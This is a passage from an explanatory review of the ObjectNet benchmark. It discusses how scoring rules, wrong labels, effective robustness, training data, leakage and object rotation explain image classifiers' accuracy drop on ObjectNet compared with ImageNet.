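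Many ObjectNet classes, such as banana and hammer, match an ImageNet class exactly. Others match loosely because ImageNet has no closer class. To be scored correct, a model must label a bench "park bench", a French press "espresso maker" and a can of pop "pop bottle". The only labels accepted for a chair are barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair, none of which fits an ordinary dining chair.

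Classes with loose matches often have very low scores. Even with Borji's boxes, AlexNet recognised none of the 132 benches and only 3% of the French presses. But it also recognised only 2% of the candles, although "candle" is an exact match, so a low score can have other causes.

By a rough count, 16 of the 113 entries are loose enough to leave many photographs without a correct answer. If ResNet-152 got every photograph in those 16 classes wrong, and all classes were the same size, it would need about 34% on the other 97 to average 29% overall. Loose matches can therefore explain at most about 5 points of the 40-to-45-point drop.

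### How the rules change one class's score

The entry for open laptops lists only "laptop", although ImageNet also has a class called "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues treat as equivalent. Suppose a network sees 100 photographs of open laptops and answers "laptop" 45 times, "notebook computer" 30 times, "computer keyboard" 15 times and "desk" 10 times.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
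| All 1,000 answers allowed, mapping file as it stands | 45% |
| All 1,000 answers allowed, "notebook computer" also correct | 75% |
| Only the 125 labels in the mapping file allowed | about 75 to 85% |

Under the last rule, the researcher ignores the network's scores for the other 875 labels and takes the highest of the 125. "Notebook computer" and "desk" are no longer available, so the network's next choice would probably be "laptop" for the notebooks, and may be for some of the desks. "Computer keyboard" is still available because keyboards are an ObjectNet class. Restricting the answers also removes some of the penalty for naming other objects in the scene.

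Borji's code lets the network answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. Taesiri and colleagues put the success rate of 36 random guesses at 31.9%, which is 36 divided by 113, so they seem to have assumed that only the overlap classes were possible answers. That may partly explain why their ResNet-50 scored higher than the deeper ResNet-152 that Barbu and colleagues tested. Restricting the answers on ObjectNet but not on ImageNet makes the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

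When an ObjectNet class has several correct labels, the network may also split its probability between them. Suppose it gives an alarm clock 25% for "analog clock", 20% for "digital clock" and 30% for "wall clock". Its top answer, "wall clock", is wrong, even though the two correct labels total 45%. Adding up the probabilities for each ObjectNet class would make the answer correct, but Borji's code ranks the 1,000 labels separately for both top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

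The code marks an answer correct if it appears anywhere in the text of the mapping entry, which can raise a network's score. For example, "plate" counts as correct for a drying rack, whose entry is "plate rack", and "cup" counts for a measuring cup. This affects only a few classes, but such details make scores from different teams hard to compare.

### One label for a photograph of several objects

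Multi-label scoring counts any correct name, so "computer keyboard" would be a right answer for a photograph of a mug beside a keyboard. If $p_i$ is the model's answer for picture $i$ and $L_i$ is the set of all labels that fit the picture, accuracy over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,p_i \in L_i\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

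This rule removed nearly all of the ten-point penalty on ImageNet pictures with several objects. Tsipras and colleagues, who measured that, also found that models name the labelled object much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random, even in pictures where most people think a different object is the main one. The models have presumably learned from the training pictures which of several objects ImageNet's label tends to name. This helps them little on ObjectNet, where the label is whatever object the worker had agreed to photograph, so the penalty there could be larger than ten points.

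Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures and found that 33.3% had more than one correct label. On these 16,666 pictures, EVA-02 gave the label of the largest object 58.8% of the time, but it gave some correct label 91.1% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 51.2% and 77.2%. This suggests that a model can lose around 30 points on such pictures if the test accepts only one object's label.

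ObjectNet's penalty is probably well below 30 points, because the workers posed the labelled object near the middle of the frame. Nobody can measure it at present because, as Borji notes, ObjectNet has no list of the other objects in its photographs. He proposes making one, but warns that multi-label scoring can reward a model that gives a correct name but has confused where the objects are. Borji's box crops already remove most of the competing objects, so any gain from multi-label scoring would overlap with the gain from the crops, and the two should not be added together.

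### Wrong labels and near-identical classes

While drawing the boxes, Borji found photographs with wrong labels, including some labelled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray, but he did not count them. He also lists groups of classes that are easy to confuse, such as "bath towel", "bed sheet", "full sized towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". Another group pairs "padlock" with "combination lock", though many combination locks are padlocks. A wrong answer within such a group may mean that the model recognised the object but chose a different word from the worker's.

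Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, a vision-language model from Google. Both models are strong and they tend to make different mistakes, so a label is suspect if they agree on a different answer. The two models agreed on 11,916 of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in the overlap classes, and their shared answer differed from the label in 8.96% of those cases.

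Some of those contradictions must be cases where both models are wrong. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues ran the same test on ImageNet pictures from the same classes, using their own corrected labels. There the models agreed with each other and contradicted the label 5.30% of the time. They attribute the excess on ObjectNet to wrong labels:

$$(0.0896 - 0.0530) \times 11{,}916 \approx 436.$$

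The estimated rate of wrong labels is 2.3% across the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs. The same method gives 4.4% for the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, and 5.8% for ImageNet-A. ObjectNet's labels therefore look fairly good, although the people who checked them were told to be lenient. Its classes may also be easier to label, since they include no dog breeds.

Volkov and colleagues call the estimate of 436 a lower bound, but that depends on their assumption that the two models are wrong together as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. Unusual poses could easily make shared errors more common, for instance if both models mistake a spatula seen edge-on for a ruler. If the models were wrong together in 7% of cases instead of 5.30%, the estimate would fall to about 234, and at 8.96% it would be zero.

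The comparison also treats the two datasets differently. On ImageNet, the corrected labels include every object that people notice at once, so a model that names the keyboard next to a mug counts as right. ObjectNet has one label per photograph, so the same answer contradicts a correct label. Some of the 436 are probably cases like this. But the estimate also leaves out the 6,658 photographs on which the models disagreed, and some of those must have wrong labels too. The true number of wrong labels could be higher or lower than 436.

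Wrong labels explain very little of the original drop. A wrong label lowers the score only if the model would otherwise have been right. For a network that is right 29% of the time, 2.3% wrong labels lower the score by about 0.7 points, and even 10% would lower it by only about 3. Wrong labels matter more for better models. At the 2.3% rate, a model that scores 88% would lose about 2 points, a sixth of the 12 points separating it from a perfect score.

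### 113 classes or all 313

Most published ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, because a classifier trained on ImageNet has no output for the other 200. Vision-language models can be tested on all 313, since they can compare a picture with any list of names. Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta introduced a family of such models in *Perception Encoder* (2025). They argue that the reduced set rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes in particular, so they tested seven models on both the reduced and full sets.

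| Model | 113 classes | All 313 classes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 88.2% | 79.0% | 9.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 88.0% | 78.1% | 9.9 |
| Perception Encoder L | 84.7% | 74.3% | 10.4 |
| SigLIP 2 L | 84.4% | 73.2% | 11.2 |
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| SigLIP 2 B | 73.6% | 59.1% | 14.5 |
| Perception Encoder B | 71.9% | 58.3% | 13.6 |

Every model scores 9 to 15 points lower on the full set than on the reduced one, and the ranking stays the same. Bolya and colleagues emphasise that the lead of their largest Perception Encoder over InternVL-C grows from 7.6 points to 11.8, which they take as a sign that their model is more general. But every model makes more mistakes on the full set, which widens the gaps in points. InternVL-C makes 1.64 times as many errors as the largest Perception Encoder on the reduced set and 1.56 times as many on the full one,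 so by that measure the lead doesn't grow.

The full set differs from the reduced one in two ways, and comparing their scores doesn't separate the two effects. It adds photographs of 200 new kinds of object, which may be harder to recognise, and it gives the model 313 names to choose from instead of 113. Some of the new names are close to old ones. "Bath towel" is an overlap class, but "full sized towel" and "bed sheet" appear only in the full set. Testing a model on photographs of the 113 classes with all 313 names available would show how much of the drop in score comes from the longer list.

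### How the wording of class names changes the score

A vision-language model turns the picture and each class name into lists of numbers and picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's, so its score depends on how the researcher words the names. OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), notes that a class name alone can be ambiguous when the word has more than one meaning. Putting the name into the phrase "a photo of a ..." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5.

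*CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) gives the example of ImageNet's class "nail", which CLIP interpreted as a fingernail. OpenAI's list of names therefore uses "metal nail". ObjectNet calls the class "Nail (fastener)". The notes in names like this and "Iron (for clothes)" would probably help a model as well as a person, but replacing ObjectNet's names with ImageNet's removes them. Some ambiguous ObjectNet names, including "Match", "Pitcher" and "Speaker", have no such note.

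Volkov and colleagues measured how class names affect ImageNet scores in an earlier paper, *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025). SigLIP 2 scored 81.1% with ImageNet's original names and 83.5% with OpenAI's. Averaging over seven phrases with OpenAI's names raised the score to 85.0%. Together, these changes added nearly 4 points, while the two best models in the table above are 0.2 points apart on the reduced set. A lead that small means little unless both models had names and phrases that suited them equally well.

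A new class name can raise a model's score without describing the pictures more accurately. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, recognised every picture in ImageNet's "canoe" class after the class was renamed "kayak". ImageNet has no kayak class, so the model had no other kayak label to choose, and many of the pictures may well show kayaks. Renaming one class can also affect accuracy on others. Changing "coffee maker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on "espresso machine" too, probably because the model had been labelling some espresso machines as coffee makers.

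Wording can partly make up for unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) added words such as "flipped", "rotated" and "upside-down" to the phrases given to three CLIP models, which raised accuracy on objects in unusual poses. On objects that were close to upright, these phrases did worse than CLIP's 80 general ones, though still better than a single plain phrase. Some of CLIP's errors on turned objects therefore come from a mismatch between the picture and the words, and not only from how the models process the image. This method is of limited use on ObjectNet, because whoever writes the phrases has to know in advance that the objects are likely to be turned.

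## The view that the drop is ordinary and shrinks with accuracy and training data

On the third view, classifiers lose accuracy on almost any test set collected in a new way, so their drop on ObjectNet does not reveal a special weakness. The drop is larger than on most such sets, but it shrinks as classifiers improve and train on more pictures.

Taori and colleagues supplied the main evidence for this view in 2020, when they tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including ObjectNet. For ObjectNet, they removed the two-pixel border, allowed only the classes it shares with ImageNet as answers, and compared each network's score with its accuracy on ImageNet's pictures of those classes. This avoids several of the scoring problems that make other teams' figures hard to compare.

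### One line for 78 networks

Taori and colleagues plotted each network's ObjectNet accuracy against its ImageNet accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the 78 "standard" networks, which had trained only on the usual ImageNet pictures with no special measures for robustness. These ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019. The fit had an r-squared of 0.95, meaning differences in ImageNet accuracy account for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet scores. ImageNet accuracy therefore predicts a standard network's ObjectNet score fairly closely, without any information about its design.

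The axes are not in ordinary percentages. Taori and colleagues first converted each accuracy $x$ to its logit,

$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. The predicted ObjectNet accuracy $\beta(x)$ for a network with ImageNet accuracy $x$ then satisfies

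$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit to the standard networks.

A straight line on these axes is curved in percentages, so the size of the drop changes unevenly as accuracy rises. Suppose $a$ is 1 and the line passes through 70% on ImageNet and 30% on ObjectNet, close to where ResNet-152 was in 2019. Moving to ObjectNet then divides every network's odds of a right answer by about 5.4.

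| Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 19% | 37 |
| 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 83% | 47% | 36 |
| 95% | 78% | 17 |
| 98% | 90% | 8 |

The line is invented, but it shows how the constant gap that Barbu and colleagues found could mislead. Their six networks score between about 56% and 83% on ImageNet as a whole, and the drop hardly changes across that range, so they concluded that the field was not reducing this weakness. On a line like this one, the gap would stay about the same for those six networks and then close quickly as accuracy passed 90%, even if nobody had worked on pose.

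### Effective robustness

A network can gain on ObjectNet by becoming a better classifier in general, or by coping better with this kind of picture in particular. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

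Their table of individual networks gives figures for ImageNetV2, the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, but the method is the same for ObjectNet. The most accurate network in the table, an EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million of Google's own pictures, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicted a score of 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points. The network scored 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

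A network with positive effective robustness can still do worse than another network on the new pictures. In the table, the ordinary ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, with an effective robustness of 0.3. A version trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 76.2%, with an effective robustness of 2.1. Each ImageNet point corresponds to about 1.1 points on the rebuilt set, so the line predicts that the second network will score about 2.3 points below the first. Its higher effective robustness made up only 1.8 of these points, so it still did about half a point worse on the new pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a network with some change and the same network without it. A useful change should raise both effective and relative robustness.

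Some later papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy, so a network can raise its score just by gaining ordinary accuracy while staying on the line.

### What moved networks off the line

Changing the architecture did not. Newer designs scored higher on both test sets and stayed close to the line.

Taori and colleagues also tested 86 networks meant to be more robust, for instance because they were trained on blurred or noisy pictures, or on pictures altered pixel by pixel to fool them. Many of these resisted artificial damage, but this hardly helped on ObjectNet. Across the networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on ObjectNet had a correlation of 0.06 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.19 with resistance to pixel-level attacks. DeepAugment, which distorts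 training pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, helped a lot on art and cartoons but gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet.

Among variants of ResNet-50, only networks trained on far more pictures consistently rose above the line on the natural test sets, including ObjectNet, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best of the accurate networks gained between one and two points. Extra data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures fell 0.2 points below the line, and five BiT networks, first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, fell 0.3 to 1.4 points below it.

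Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the training set shrank, but the networks stayed on the same line. Training on 125, 250 or 500 classes instead of 1,000 did not change effective robustness either. They measured robustness only on ImageNetV2 in both experiments, but it seems that more pictures of the same kind make a network more accurate without making it more robust, and that improving its robustness takes pictures of a different kind.

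Taori and colleagues thought in 2020 that even a thousand times more data was "far from closing the accuracy gaps" and that progress would probably need new algorithms. Barbu and colleagues had similarly suggested that it would need new architectures. ObjectNet scores then rose quickly, mostly because of training data.

### The same pattern on other test sets

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the line also appears beyond ImageNet and its relatives, using over 3,000 trained models and tasks that included satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and estimating the pose of rendered objects. It plotted accuracy on probit axes, which are similar to logit axes. On ImageNetV2, r-squared was 0.996 across 219 models. On two rebuilt versions of the test set for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, it was at least 0.995. Older methods such as nearest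 neighbours, which compare a picture with stored examples, fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the number of training pictures moved models along the line but not away from it.

Not every pair of test sets produces a line. One task was to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training pictures. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an r-squared of 0.44.

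### ObjectNet scores from 2019 to 2025

ResNet-152, trained on 1.3 million pictures, scored 29% on ObjectNet in 2019. The BiT paper reports 58.7% for its largest network, which trained on 300 million labelled pictures from Google and then on ImageNet, where it scored 87.5%. Both ObjectNet scores are for the classes it shares with ImageNet, and the second, from about a year later, is double the first.

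CLIP, released in 2021, did much better on ObjectNet than ResNets with similar ImageNet accuracy. With the standard centre crop, Taesiri and colleagues found that it scored 30 points higher on ObjectNet than a ResNet-50 with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. In OpenAI's paper, the largest CLIP model scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 76.2% on ImageNet, while a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy scored 32.6% on ObjectNet.

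The table compares CLIP with later models. The first two rows are Taesiri and colleagues' measurements, and the rest come from a comparison by Bolya and colleagues, who developed Perception Encoder. CoCa and LiT-22B are Google models. All the models except the ResNet-50 are vision-language models, which classified the pictures by comparing them with class names.

| Model | Training pictures | Input width in pixels | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
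|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 224 | 75.8% | 36.2% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 224 | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| CoCa | 4.8 billion | 576 | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| LiT-22B | 15 billion | 224 | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 10 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder G | 5.4 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 88.2% |

The last three models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that ObjectNet has become the easier test. On ImageNet a model chooses among 1,000 names, including 120 breeds of dog, while on the overlap classes it may choose among only 113. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder G gets 79.0%.

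A fair comparison would use accuracy on ImageNet's pictures of the same 113 classes, with the same list of answers, and the result depends heavily on that accuracy. If Perception Encoder G scored 95% on those pictures, the invented line above would predict 78% on ObjectNet, and the model would be 10 points above the line. If it scored 98%, the line would predict 90%, and the model would be slightly below it. These scores therefore don't settle whether the newest models have any effective robustness on ObjectNet or are just very accurate.

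The case is much clearer for CLIP, which would have to score about 92% on ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes for general accuracy alone to explain its 66.3% on ObjectNet. That seems very unlikely for a model with 75% on ImageNet overall. Similarly, among the more accurate models, Perception Encoder G has almost the same ImageNet score as the large ImageNet-trained vision transformer that Hwang and colleagues list, but scores 35 points higher on ObjectNet. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the two teams scored their models.

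Some models are far above the line, so the simplest form of the third view, in which better classifiers just move up that line, is wrong. But the rise also counts against Barbu and colleagues' claim that designers would have to change the architecture to deal with rotation and viewpoint directly, because none of the gains described here came from a component built for that purpose.

### Whether captions or pictures made the difference

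CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. It learned from captions instead of class labels, it trained on 400 million pictures, and its training method, contrastive learning, rewarded it for matching each picture with its own caption and not with others. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of these differences mattered, using ObjectNet as one of their test sets.

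In their cleanest experiment, they kept the pictures the same and changed only the kind of label. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures with the captions, as OpenAI had trained CLIP, and another with the ordinary class labels. On most of the test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line. Starting the caption training from OpenAI's already trained text encoder, the part of CLIP that processes captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

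The second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust, YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the pictures alone and trained it as a classifier on 1.7 million of them. They labelled these with a crude text search, so a picture with "church" in its caption got the label "church". This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and models trained on these Flickr pictures consistently had more of it than models trained on ImageNet.

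Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred combinations of class names and phrases with a trained CLIP model. Some appeared to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the pictures it trained on. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

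The experiments are far smaller than CLIP. The best model trained on the recovered captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 9.1% on ObjectNet, and scores this low leave little room for a robust model to stand out. Fang and colleagues also ruled out training set size as the explanation based on the earlier experiments with parts of a dataset; they did not train on 400 million ImageNet-like pictures. Some later evidence points the same way, though less directly. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained small CLIP models in 30 sizes and found that, for most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder past a certain point lowered average accuracy over 30 tasks. Once the text encoder was big enough, the gains came mainly from enlarging the image encoder.

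### Which property of the pictures matters

Fang and colleagues show that the choice of training pictures matters, but not which property of the pictures helps. More varied views are an obvious candidate. A class with 13 views from above in ImageNet might have thousands in a collection of billions of pictures, even if photographers' habits are the same.

Results from the Perception Encoder give slight support to this view. Bolya and colleagues trained the model on still pictures, then briefly on 22 million captioned videos. For each video, the model averaged its summaries of eight frames and matched the result to one caption, which should encourage it to treat different views of a thing alike. Its ObjectNet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. But the videos came with new, more detailed captions, and in an earlier test with a less developed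 version of the model, most of the gain came from the videos' original titles and descriptions. The researchers did not separate the effect of the extra views from that of the extra text.

A wider vocabulary seems to matter less, because among the networks trained on 11,000 or 21,000 ImageNet classes, the BiT networks did not gain. This comparison is only suggestive, though, since web captions cover far more than ImageNet's nouns.

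Higher resolution helps a little. If many ObjectNet objects are small in the frame, as the framing view suggests, a larger input gives the model more detail. The vision-language model EVA 18B scored 82.2% on ObjectNet with 224-pixel inputs, and its 336-pixel version scored 83.6%, while the ImageNet score barely changed. But LiT-22B reached 87.6% with 224 pixels, so resolution can't be the main reason for the rise.

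Training methods also affect ObjectNet accuracy. Bolya and colleagues used the same 2.3 billion pictures but added heavy random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points. This gain is small next to the 30-point gap between ResNet-50 and CLIP.

### Whether test pictures leaked into the training data

The ObjectNet photographs have been public since 2019, and the newest models train on billions of pictures from the web. If those included some of the test pictures, with captions naming the objects, a model could have memorised the answers. The red border around each test picture makes it possible to filter them out, but only if the people preparing the training data check for it.

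Leakage can't explain the early part of the rise. A 2017 paper had already described Google's collection of 300 million pictures before ObjectNet was released, so ObjectNet photographs can't have contributed to BiT's 58.7%. The Flickr pictures that Fang and colleagues used date from 2014 or earlier, and models trained on them were still more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Leakage is possible for CLIP and later models, but it seems unlikely to account for much of the rise, because ObjectNet has only 50,000 photographs and a copy would be of little use without a caption naming the object. Researchers could check by searching the training data for near-copies, or by scoring the same models on new photographs taken with the same app.

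Choosing among models by their test scores is a more likely problem. Bolya and colleagues chose their training method by comparing versions on ImageNet and on the average of six test sets, including ObjectNet. No test pictures entered the training data, but the method suits ObjectNet partly because they used ObjectNet scores to choose it. Recht and colleagues found that a decade of similar selection did little to distort ImageNet scores, so it probably raised the ObjectNet score by a point or two at most.

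### What a straight line can explain

An obvious objection to the third view is that the linear relationship between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy doesn't explain why a network that scores 70% on ImageNet scores 30% on ObjectNet.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial answer, a simple mathematical model in which such lines have to appear. Pictures are points in a space with many dimensions $d$, and each of two classes forms a round cloud. The new test set changes the clouds in three ways. It multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, they prove that

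$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is one half, for example, a classifier with 84% accuracy, or one standard deviation, drops to half a standard deviation, or 69%. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space with very many dimensions, a random push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so it does about the same to all of them.

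The proof assumes that the classifier was trained without any information about the push. Miller and colleagues point out that extra training data may contain such information, which can lift a classifier above the line. That fits CLIP, whose training data may have included objects in settings like ObjectNet's. The proof also fails when the spread of the clouds changes shape, which fits the exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, r-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted set.

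The model is only an analogy for ObjectNet. It has two classes, so its line passes through 50% on both test sets and can't describe a network that falls from 70% to 30%. Even a perfect theory of the line would leave open the main question, which is what sets its height, because shifts in pose, framing or class names could each produce a line. Whatever sets the height is common to all 78 networks.

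In experiments, however, changing the training pictures alters the height, while changing the architecture doesn't. That makes a gap in the data a better explanation than a flaw in the design, and partly supports Barbu and colleagues, who blamed the narrow range of views in web photographs. *ConceptScope* (2025) found a related pattern within ImageNet. Across 34 networks, those that did better on pictures with the most common settings for their class also tended to do better on pictures with the rarest.

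To measure how much of the drop is due to pose, researchers could fit two lines to the same networks' results, one for ObjectNet's upright objects and one for its tilted ones. The gap between the lines would show how much tilting lowers accuracy for networks at every level of accuracy. It would also include the effect of the hands that hold the tilted objects, which researchers could remove only by using pictures that differ only in rotation.

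## Does rotating an object cause errors when nothing else changes?

ObjectNet cannot isolate the effect of rotation, because its upright and tilted teapots are different teapots, photographed in different homes. A renderer, which is software that draws pictures of a three-dimensional model, can turn one teapot to any angle and keep its shape, colour, lighting, distance and background the same. If a classifier labels the teapot correctly when it is upright but labels it a helmet at 90 degrees, the rotation caused the error.

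### Random poses of a school bus

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test in *Strike (with) a Pose*, using 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They described each pose by three angles and three coordinates for the object's position relative to the camera. They drew all six numbers at random many times, rendered the objects on a plain grey background, and gave the images to Inception-v3, a network that scores 77.5% on ImageNet. For the median object, the network was right on only 3.1% of the poses. The often-quoted claim that networks misclassify 97% of an object's poses comes from this result.

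The 97% reflects changes in position and size as well as rotation. Only the object's centre had to stay in the frame, so the edge could cut part of it off, and the distance from the camera varied over a range of 28 units. When Alcorn and colleagues checked that the network recognised the models in ordinary views, they put the camera 4, 6 or 8 units away. Most of the random poses therefore showed the object smaller than any of those views did, and small objects are hard for networks to recognise in any pose. But Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which changed in size and position as a bus did but look much the same when rotated. Size and position therefore can't explain most of the errors, unless balls are just easier to recognise.

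In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues changed one of the six pose numbers at a time. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly, then tried 100 new values of one number while keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians.

| What changed | New poses misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
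| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Turn about the upright axis (yaw) | 69% | 10° |
| Tip forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8° |
| Tilt to one side (roll) | 81% | 9° |

The middle column is the clearest evidence in the paper that rotation alone causes errors. In the last column, an 8-degree tip was enough to change the network's answer, but the network may still recognise a bus standing upright on its wheels after a much larger tip. The starting poses in that column came from a space in which the network was nearly always wrong, so many of them were probably already close to an error.

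Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. They changed each pose number slightly, measured how the probability of that label changed, and then adjusted the pose in the direction that raised the probability. This method produced the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. They had chosen labels that the network often gave that object by mistake, so the high rates do not mean that changing a bus's pose can produce any label.

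### Whether different networks fail on the same poses

To see if the errors carried over to other networks, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4%. These figures are weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also got 99.7% of random poses wrong. ResNet-50's errors are better evidence, because 27.7% of them had the same wrong label that Inception-v3 gave, far more than chance would produce among 1,000 labels.

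The researchers also tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, on the 13 objects it could recognise in ordinary views. It was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. The two systems were built for different tasks and trained on different pictures, so this gap is good evidence that they fail on many of the same poses. Some of these failures may occur because the object is far away.

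### Thirty-eight networks, one angle at a time

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny kept the object's distance and position fixed. They placed 17 object models upright, including a fire engine, a rocking chair and a hammerhead shark, and turned each about one axis in steps of 2 degrees. They used three axes or starting positions per object and left out rotations that would produce an ordinary view, such as a truck seen from its other side. They showed each object against two suitable backgrounds and a grey one, which gave 27,540 pictures. The 1,683 pictures in which the object was within 10 degrees of upright served as the control.

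All 38 networks did worse on the turned objects than on the control, by 29.5 percentage points on average. The losses ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet were the weakest, and those first trained on its larger version did better. Convolutional networks and transformers were similarly affected.

The best result came from Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a Google network with 480 million parameters that trained on 300 million extra pictures. A version with 66 million parameters did no better than many networks trained on far fewer pictures, so a network seems to need both the extra data and the size to benefit. The SWAG models trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures but did not beat EfficientNet-L2, perhaps because Google's training included rotated and slanted copies of pictures.

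Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, describe the 14.5% as the share of random poses that this network missed. In the original paper, it is the drop in accuracy compared with upright objects. The miss rate is at least as high as the drop, and the two are nearly the same if the network recognised almost every upright object.

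Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned 90 degrees out of plane, and it partly recovered as the rotation approached 180 degrees. This is probably because an upside-down jeep still shows a side or an end, while a jeep tipped by 90 degrees may show only its underside. Abbas and Deny note that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car, so some of these errors reflect information missing from the image. Others don't, such as when the best network mistook a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp and a tank for a shield.

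For most networks, in-plane rotation was only slightly less harmful than out-of-plane rotation. In-plane rotation hides no part of the object, so this result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar orientation itself.

Rotating an object also changes how well it fits its background. When Abbas and Deny rotated an object in-plane and left the background upright, the weaker networks did better than when the whole picture was rotated. The strongest networks did worse, and they improved when the background was replaced with plain grey. Probably, an upright road helps weaker networks recognise a truck, while the mismatch between the road and an upside-down truck confuses stronger ones.

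### How rotation combines with size

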